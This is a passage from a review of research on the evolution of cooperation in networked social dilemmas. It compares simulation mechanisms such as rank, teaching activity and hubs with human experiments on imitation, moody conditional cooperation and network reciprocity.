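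With μ = 0.3, cooperators died out by a temptation of 1.3 when there were no long-range contacts (p = 0), but survived up to 2 when p = 0.05. With μ = 0.12 and p = 0.03, more than half the population cooperated at every temptation between 1 and 2. The paper compares this to the effect of scale-free networks with accumulated payoffs.

Timing explains why p should be small but not zero. Suppose b is 2 and a cooperating and a defecting teacher each have two cooperating neighbours. The defector earns 4 and the cooperator 2, so the defector's attempt to convert the cooperator succeeds with a probability of 73 per cent, and the reverse attempt with 27 per cent. Once each teacher's neighbours have copied it, the defector earns nothing and the cooperator earns 4. The cooperator's attempt now succeeds with a probability of 88 per cent and the defector's with 12 per cent. Contact between the teachers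 therefore helps cooperation if it comes after their neighbours have copied them. At p = 0.03, a teacher tries to convert a distant one about once in 33 rounds. At very low p, chance events can wipe out an isolated cooperating teacher before it converts anyone.

The teachers also need followers of their own. Perc and colleagues calculate that if teachers are placed at random so that no two share a neighbour, they can fill about 14 per cent of the lattice. At b = 2, cooperation among teachers stayed low when they made up 25 per cent of the population but rose markedly at 10 per cent. At 7 per cent the feedback still worked, but there were too few cooperating teachers to support the rest. The best share of teachers fell as the temptation rose.

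Full teachers need not be rare on lattices without long-range contacts. Cooperation there was highest when they made up about half the players, because only a neighbouring teacher could readily convert a defecting teacher. Long-range contacts make this conversion possible without taking up places next to the teacher.

The two accounts of hubs are largely compatible, because linked hubs may still rarely look at each other. A hub with 20 contacts, only one of which is a hub, looks at that hub in 5 per cent of its revisions. This is close to the best values of p on the lattice, though the match may be a coincidence. Both accounts also require some contact between hubs, since a defecting hub that no influential player can reach keeps its strategy for longer.

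Cooperation fell when Zhihai Rong and colleagues rewired scale-free networks in 2007 so that players of similar degree, including hubs, linked mainly to one another. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014) describes their explanation that closely connected hubs spread defection while isolated hubs offer cooperators a refuge. According to Perc and colleagues, though, isolating the hubs helped only at very high temptations and reduced cooperation at moderate ones when copying was noisy. At high temptations most ordinary players defect, and much of the remaining cooperation is in small colonies around isolated influential cooperators.

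Santos and Pacheco's shuffled networks fit this picture only loosely. Hubs remain linked to one another after shuffling, since about 3 per cent of link ends still lead to players with 100 or more contacts. The fall in cooperation after shuffling must therefore depend on how the links among hubs are arranged as well as on how many there are.

### The claim that diversity changes the dilemma

Santos, Pinheiro and colleagues (2011) brought several of these mechanisms together in *Role of diversity in the evolution of cooperation*. They conclude that differences in the number of interactions, in the choice of role models and in contributions each significantly raise the chances of cooperation. They argue that diversity between individuals changes the dilemma that the whole population faces, and that this diversity can arise on its own when people organise their own social ties.

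Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos made this claim precise with the gradient of selection, finding coexistence on regular networks and coordination on uneven ones. But not all the mechanisms produce coordination. On lattices with unequal teaching activity, Szolnoki and Szabó found full cooperation at low temptations, a mixture of cooperators and defectors at intermediate ones, and full defection at higher ones. The range of temptations that gives a mixture narrows as noise rises and vanishes at very high noise, where the population switches from full cooperation to full defection at a single temptation. This switch depends on the temptation, whereas on uneven networks the same temptation can lead to either full cooperation or full defection.

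Later work limits the general claim that diversity promotes cooperation. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, show that whether unequal degrees help or harm cooperation depends on differences in how often players revise their strategies. In a public goods game, *Perceptual rationality* finds that diversity can harm cooperation when the pot grows by a small factor, which makes the dilemma severe, and can help when the factor is large, especially in structured populations. This result counts against the view that diversity matters most where cooperation is hardest.

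The mechanisms' effects do not simply add up. In the simulations of Amaral and colleagues, random payoffs helped less on scale-free networks than on random ones, and Perc and Wang's preference for high earners helped less on networks that already favoured cooperators. Wang, however, found that two differences could reinforce each other on uneven networks, where cooperation did better when hubs both gave their own strategy more weight and consulted more neighbours. Teaching activity and degree also work well together when hubs are the strong teachers. *Collective influence in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2016) takes that arrangement as its simplest case and adds that players with few contacts can be among the best spreaders if hubs surround them.

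### Predictions side by side

The table compares the mechanisms on five points. "Expected" marks an inference from the copying formula; the other entries rest on simulations.

| Source of diversity | Needs an uneven network | Survives normalised payoffs | Best amount | Effect of noise | When the trait evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | No | Expected on lattices | The widest spread tested | Gain expected to fade as noise rises | Open for rank; earned wealth can sustain cooperation |
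| Preference for high earners | No | Expected, but weaker | About half the players if strong, everyone if weak | Gain at every level tested | Players converge on one value |
| Degrees of cooperation | No | Expected, but weaker | Gain levels off as levels are added | Extra levels help most at low noise | One level survives |
| Number of contacts | Yes | Mostly not | Moderate inequality for reliability, more for a higher average | Careless, well-connected players undo the gain | Depends on how links change |
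| Teaching activity | No | Yes | About half weak teachers, or more with long-range contacts | No gain near zero, largest when high | Inequality arises by itself |

On a lattice where each player has four contacts, averaging payoffs over contacts acts like multiplying the noise by four, which the rank mechanism should withstand at K = 0.1. If players prefer to imitate high earners, averaging also divides the strength of that preference, u, by four, so a strong preference of 1 becomes a weak one of 0.25. On scale-free networks, averaging removes the hubs' income advantage but does not change teaching activity.

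The sharpest contrast in the last column is that evolving aspirations converged on a single value, while evolving teaching activities in the model of Szolnoki and Perc went from equal to exponentially distributed. The difference probably comes from how copying works in each model. In the aspiration model, the copier takes the neighbour's u along with its strategy, so copying can only remove variety. In the teaching model, the copier keeps its own activity and the copied player's activity increases, so copying creates differences. Partial cooperation follows the first pattern because the level of cooperation is itself the strategy being copied, while wealth follows the second because successful players keep what they earn.

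Differences in degree can help or hinder cooperation, because a player who copies another's strategy does not also acquire that player's links. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, players can change their partners as well as their strategies, and this helps cooperators. *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* instead finds that fluctuating links hinder cooperation.

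### Why the critical values do not form a ranking

The three studies' thresholds are not directly comparable because they measure different things, although all three set K to 0.1. Rank raised the critical temptation to 1.34, teaching activity raised it to 1.26 on a scale-free network, and a preference for high earners raised the critical r to 0.31.

The games have different payoffs. A cooperator with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 1.38 in the cost-and-benefit game at r = 0.31 and 2 in the "temptation only" form.

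The same K does not mean the same noise when players have different numbers of contacts, as Perc and Szolnoki warn. With normalised payoffs and K = 0.1, a player with four contacts is as error-prone as one with accumulated payoffs and K = 0.4, and a hub with 200 contacts is as error-prone as one with accumulated payoffs and K = 20. The baselines without diversity also differ, with cooperators dying out at a temptation of 1.01 in the rank study and 1.09 in the study of teaching activity. Hubs with accumulated payoffs often have no threshold to compare, because cooperators survive at every temptation up to 2.

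Running all the models on one network with one game and one copying rule would remove these differences but would not produce a single ranking, because the amplitude of rank, the strength of a preference and the ratio of teaching activities have no common unit. The order could also change with the noise K. A tenfold difference in teaching activity offsets a payoff gap of 0.23 at K = 0.1. At K = 2 it offsets a gap of 4.6, which is more than a cooperator on a square lattice can earn.

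A common set-up like this would be more useful for testing the qualitative predictions. If the copying formula is right, raising the noise on a lattice should reduce the gain from rank and increase the gain from teaching activity. The two mechanisms look almost identical at the low noise Perc and Szolnoki used to compare them.

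## Experiments with people

The predicted gains in cooperation from hubs, rank and teaching activity all depend on players comparing payoffs and copying their neighbours. Experiments with paid volunteers can test whether people behave this way, and whether they cooperate more on the networks that favour cooperation in simulations.

### A lattice and an uneven network

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) directly tested the predicted benefit of hubs. In December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18, from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragón, played the game at the same time through a website. The software placed 625 of them on a 25 by 25 square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. It assigned positions at random, so students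 in the same room were seldom neighbours.

In each round, a student made one choice that applied to all neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and the other payoffs were 0, so the temptation was 10/7, or 1.43. The instructions referred to the two choices only as colours. The students played 51 rounds with the same neighbours, then 59 rounds in which the software reshuffled the neighbours every time. They did not know the number of rounds in advance.

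On both networks, cooperation began at about 60 per cent of choices, fell quickly to about 40 per cent and then more slowly to about 30 per cent, and the two curves nearly coincided. Individual students ranged from almost never cooperating to almost always, and the spread was statistically the same on both networks. In the reshuffled rounds, cooperation was low from the start. Those rounds always came second, so the low start may partly reflect what the students had already learned.

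Hubs cooperated about as much as other players, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no significant trend in cooperation with the number of contacts. This evidence is weak because the network had few hubs. About 57 per cent of players had two contacts and only about 17 of the 604 had ten or more, according to the formula used to build the network. The largest hub had 16 contacts, compared with about 200 in the simulations of 10,000 players.

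The display also hid the hubs' main advantage, their higher total payoffs. Students saw their neighbours' last choices and payoffs, but the software had divided each payoff by the neighbour's number of contacts so that nobody could guess that number. In simulations where players compare payoffs normalised in this way, hubs rarely sustain cooperation at a temptation of 1.43. The experiment therefore shows that an uneven network does not raise cooperation by itself, but it did not test how people would respond to a hub whose high total payoff they could see.

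### Do people copy better-paid neighbours?

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) set out to measure the imitation rule that people use. They placed 400 biology students in groups of 16, each on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined. A cooperator in effect paid 0.10 euros per neighbour to give that neighbour 0.30 euros. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, while those in the other ten got new neighbours every round. Cooperation began at about 70 per cent in both conditions and declined in the same way.

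Students were more likely to switch strategies the more the best-paid neighbour with the other strategy earned relative to them. But they sometimes switched even when all four neighbours shared their strategy. In that situation, defectors turned to cooperation 25 per cent of the time and cooperators turned to defection 28 per cent of the time, although the second figure is based on only 45 cases.

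Clusters of cooperators cannot last when players change strategy unprompted so often. If a cooperator and its four cooperating neighbours each have a 28 per cent chance of defecting, all five cooperate again in only 19 per cent of rounds. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who copied the best neighbour but also made random choices at the rate seen in the experiment, and found almost the same level of cooperation with fixed and changing neighbours.

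Helbing and Yu objected in *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) that 25 rounds may be too few. In their simulations on the same kind of lattice, random changes raised the average payoff over the first 25 rounds, so the students may have had a reason to experiment. When simulated players also played against themselves, payoffs recovered only after about 40 rounds, and Helbing and Yu recommended at least 60. The Aragón students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and showed no recovery, although they did not play against themselves.

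Copying is hard to detect because defection usually pays best, so a player who defects for any reason appears to be copying the most successful neighbour. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, addressed this with 169 volunteers on a 13 by 13 lattice, where each had eight neighbours and the payoffs were 7, 10 and 0 cents. More than 70 per cent of choices matched the best-paid neighbour's. When they moved the players to random positions on the lattice but kept each player's sequence of choices, the match was about as good. In a questionnaire afterwards, no participant reported copying the best-paid neighbour.

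Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same check to the data from the 400 students. About 75 per cent of choices matched the best neighbour's, slightly but significantly more than chance would produce.

In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) used a more direct method, varying whether participants could see their neighbours' earnings. Nine groups of 16 participants played for 50 rounds on four by four lattices. Five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and four saw only the choices.

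Average cooperation fell similarly whether earnings were hidden or visible, from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent. When payoffs were equal, participants changed strategy about 29 per cent of the time in both conditions. Grujić and Lenaerts estimate that a payoff gap of 10 points raised this to about 35 per cent when earnings were hidden and 44 per cent when they were visible. The larger response to visible earnings is the best evidence that people imitate better-paid neighbours, though Grujić and Lenaerts caution that it could also be an emotional reaction to earning less.

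Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both conditions, so participants who were guided by earnings moved towards defection. The estimates suggest that seeing earnings slightly reduced cooperation.

These experiments also give a rough value for the noise K. In the simulations, K is measured on a scale where mutual cooperation yields 1 more than mutual defection. On this scale, Traulsen and colleagues' fitted copying rule gives a K of about 4, assuming that they measured payoffs in euros. The estimates from the visible-earnings groups give nearly the same value. Both values are approximate because they describe how people respond to a well-paid neighbour, not to one picked at random, but they are about 40 times the K = 0.1 used in most lattice simulations.

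At K = 4, a player who earns 1 more than its neighbour is copied by that neighbour only about 1.3 times as often as it copies the neighbour, so the feedback around high-ranked players would be very weak. But differences in teaching activity would keep their full effect. Testing this prediction would require an experiment in which some participants have more influence over others for reasons other than their earnings. None of the experiments described here included such a difference or assigned participants different aspirations.

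### Moody conditional cooperation

If people respond only weakly to payoffs, something else must guide most of their choices. In the 13 by 13 experiment, Grujić and colleagues found that a player's next choice depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on what the player had just done. They called players who follow this pattern moody conditional cooperators.

A moody conditional cooperator who has just cooperated is more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours did too. One who has just defected is unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely the more neighbours cooperated. The table gives the probabilities calculated from values fitted to this experiment.

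| Neighbours who cooperated in the last round | Chance of cooperating after cooperating | Chance of cooperating after defecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 15% |
| Half | 69% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 5% |

The volunteers first played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 with changing ones and finally 58 with fixed ones. In the last part, 91 of the 169 were moody conditional cooperators, 69 defected always or most of the time, and 9 cooperated always or most of the time. The three types earned similar amounts on average in simulations of such a mixture, so players had little reason to change type.

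Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern in Aragón on both networks, and among players with two, three and four contacts. The differences in payoff per contact that students saw did not predict their next choice. Cooperation fell slowly throughout, which the researchers attribute to a small, steady number of moody players giving up and becoming defectors.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) reports that at least five independent experiments have shown the pattern, one of them with visitors aged 17 to 87 at a fair in Barcelona. Researchers disagree about why it arises. In the 13 by 13 experiment it largely disappeared when neighbours changed every round, which suggests that players were rewarding and punishing particular partners. But in the data from the 400 students, the 2012 reanalysis by Grujić and colleagues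 found it to the same extent with fixed and changing neighbours. The students with changing neighbours seldom met the same people in the next round, so they had little chance to reward or punish particular partners.

### Why the network stops mattering

In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) simulated 10,000 players who behaved like the participants in the 13 by 13 experiment. Some nearly always cooperated, some nearly always defected and the rest were moody. Cooperation reached the same level on a square lattice, a random graph and a scale-free network, and in a well-mixed population.

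A short calculation shows why. Let ρ be the share of players who cooperate in a round and q the chance that a moody player does. With the values behind the table above, q in the next round is

$$q' = (0.38+0.62\rho)\,q+(0.15-0.10\rho)(1-q)$$

The first term covers moody players who have just cooperated and the second those who have just defected. Once q stops changing, it equals

$$q=\frac{0.15-0.10\rho}{0.77-0.72\rho}$$

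Suppose that 5 per cent of players cooperate 80 per cent of the time, 41 per cent cooperate 20 per cent of the time and 54 per cent are moody, which is roughly the mixture in the last part of the experiment. The moody players' cooperation rate, q, then settles at 21 per cent and overall cooperation at 24 per cent, close to the volunteers' rate of about 20 per cent.

These equations include neither the number of contacts nor anyone's payoff. A hub with 16 contacts and a player with two respond in the same way if half of their neighbours cooperate. Nobody looks at a hub's income, so a high income attracts no followers, and neither would a high rank. The calculation assumes that a player's neighbours cooperate as often as the population as a whole. Cooperators could cluster on a fixed network, but the simulations matched the calculation so closely that any clustering must be slight.

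The mixture of types still affects cooperation. If 10 per cent of the population changed from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, overall cooperation would rise from 24 to 30 per cent. Almost all of that gain would come from the choices of the players who changed, because moody players who have just defected do not respond to more cooperative neighbours. Diversity of behaviour in this model therefore changes the average level of cooperation without setting off a feedback like the one around hubs.

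The model's probabilities come from one experiment with one set of payoffs, and Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues point out that they have no rule for how the probabilities change with the payoffs. The model therefore cannot show whether a larger benefit from cooperation would make the network affect cooperation.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

Moody conditional cooperation describes what people do but not why. Cimini and Sánchez looked for a process that would produce it. In their simulations, each player has its own version of the moody rule and revises it during play. They tried seven ways of revising it, including proportional imitation, the Fermi rule, death–birth updating and copying the best neighbour.

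All the rules based on copying failed. Under these rules, the final level of cooperation usually depended on the network, and in most runs only one version of the moody rule survived, which differed from run to run. When players instead chose the best reply to their neighbours' last choices, everyone ended up defecting.

Only reinforcement learning matched the experiments. A player using it repeats choices whose payoffs have met its aspiration level and avoids those whose payoffs have fallen short, without looking at anyone else's payoff. With an aspiration level between the punishment and reward payoffs, players cooperated about 30 per cent of the time on every network, and the values in their moody rules settled at levels similar to those measured in people. Adding permanent defectors lowered overall cooperation but left the other players' rules unchanged.

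The lack of a network effect fits Zhou and colleagues' theorem, under which network structure does not matter when players judge only their own payoffs and selection is weak. The lack of an effect depends on the aspiration level. When players were satisfied with mutual defection, cooperation could survive on fixed networks but not in a well-mixed population.

*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (Realpe-Gómez, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) models players who learn from what they earned and what they could have earned, and who also feel some pressure to follow a social norm of cooperation. The model reproduces the fall in cooperation on the Aragón lattice, from 60 per cent to what the researchers put at around 35 per cent, and the spread of individual cooperation rates. Realpe-Gómez and colleagues assumed that networks are irrelevant in order to solve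 the model, so these results are not further evidence that they are.

### When a fixed network does help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, argued that most earlier experiments had offered too small a benefit for cooperating. Theory does not predict that every network helps cooperators. Under the rule for death–birth updating, the benefit-to-cost ratio has to exceed the number of neighbours, and in most of the experiments it did not. For games that do not split neatly into a benefit and a cost, the equivalent ratio is

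$$\frac{R+T-P-S}{T+P-R-S}$$

which gives 17/3, or 5.67, for payoffs of 7, 10 and 0.

The experiments tested the rule by arranging participants in rings. In the first, 109 people at Yale University played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Cooperation stayed high and stable when neighbours were fixed, and it declined when positions changed every round.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online and combined benefit-to-cost ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours, over 15 rounds. Cooperation stabilised when the ratio was greater than the number of neighbours and kept falling otherwise. The difference remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio, so the greater benefit of cooperating does not fully explain it. Cooperators formed clusters only when the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, and defectors in those conditions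 no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

Participants also experimented less in those games. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1 per cent of the time when the condition held and 14.1 per cent when it did not. At a rate of 5.1 per cent, a cooperator and its four neighbours would all cooperate again in 77 per cent of rounds, compared with 19 per cent at the rate found among the 400 students.

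The table compares this experiment with others. One is *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), in which groups of 24 people played a public goods game on five kinds of network, from separate cliques to a random regular network.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Equivalent benefit-to-cost ratio | Result with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
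| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | Shape of the network had no significant effect |
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Declined as with changing neighbours |
| Grujić and colleagues, 13 by 13 lattice | 8 | 5.67 | Declined to about 20% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | Declined to 30–40% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Declined to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, uneven network | 3.1 on average | 5.67 | Declined to about 30% |
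| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | 2 | 6 | High and stable |

The first three rows fit the rule, but the next three do not. Rand and colleagues suggest that the Aragón students may have experimented more than older participants would, and note that the Aragón experiment tested each network only once. Grujić and Lenaerts, who chose their payoffs to satisfy the rule and expected between 45 and 60 per cent cooperation, concluded that the rule may need revision.

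Random changes of strategy could explain these exceptions, because they raise the ratio that cooperation needs. Rand and colleagues calculate that with random changes at 5.1 per cent, the ratio must exceed 4.99 for players with four neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts used a ratio of 5, barely above that threshold, and their participants changed strategy often. Allen and colleagues' estimate also suggests a different threshold for the uneven network in Aragón. The ratio has to exceed the average number of contacts that a player's neighbours have, which was about 4.6, rather than the average number that players have.

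A benefit-to-cost ratio above the number of neighbours may also matter simply because it lets a cooperator gain from having a single cooperating neighbour. A cooperator with two neighbours pays the cost twice, and if the ratio is above 2, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour more than covers that. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would produce the same results without copying anyone.

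Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, showed that players who learn only from their own payoffs can reproduce the main contrast. Each player has a probability of cooperating and compares its average payoff per neighbour, r, with an aspiration A. The strength of its reaction is

$$s=\tanh[\beta(r-A)]$$

where β sets its sensitivity. A positive s makes the player more likely to repeat its last choice, and a negative s makes it less likely.

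Suppose the aspiration A is 1, β is 0.2 and cooperating costs 1 per neighbour. On a ring where each player has two neighbours and the benefit is 6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns (6 − 2)/2 = 2. This is above its aspiration, so its probability of cooperating rises, for example from 80 to 84 per cent. With a benefit of 2 it earns 0, and the probability falls from 80 to 64 per cent. Two neighbouring cooperators can therefore keep each other cooperating when the benefit is large, as long as they stay neighbours. With six neighbours and a benefit of 6, one cooperating neighbour is not enough, because the cooperator again earns 0. In the simulations, fixed neighbours increased cooperation when the benefit was large and players had few neighbours.

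Rand and colleagues' experiments show that fixed neighbours can help cooperation. They do not test whether hubs help, because all the players in their rings had the same number of neighbours, apart from small changes when someone dropped out.

### Changing partners and unequal wealth

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* that cooperation failed when players could change their links only rarely, but stayed high when they could do so often. Players tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. This agrees with Van Segbroeck and colleagues' models, in which cooperators do well if they can escape defectors quickly. However, the experiment did not vary how fast individual players could react.

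In 2015, Akihiro Nishi and colleagues gave 1,462 people equal or unequal starting wealth in a public goods game on networks, and varied whether they could see their neighbours' wealth. Unequal starting wealth did little harm by itself. Making wealth visible lowered cooperation, total wealth and the number of links between players. When starting wealth was unequal, making it visible also led to more inequality than hiding it. In the rank model, followers copy a high-ranked neighbour because they can compare payoffs, so visible differences should help cooperators. The experiment suggests the opposite, though its players could also change their links and differed only in starting wealth, not in the size of their payoffs.

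Oliver Hauser and colleagues (2019) studied repeated public goods games in which players sometimes differed in how much they could contribute and how productive their contributions were. Groups did best when the more productive players could also contribute more, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive players could contribute more. The researchers' theory predicts that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that cooperation can require some inequality in wealth when players differ in productivity. Chen, Zhou and Wang's aspiration model gives a similar result for players with high aspirations. In the rank model, by contrast, a player's rank is unrelated to how much good its cooperation does.
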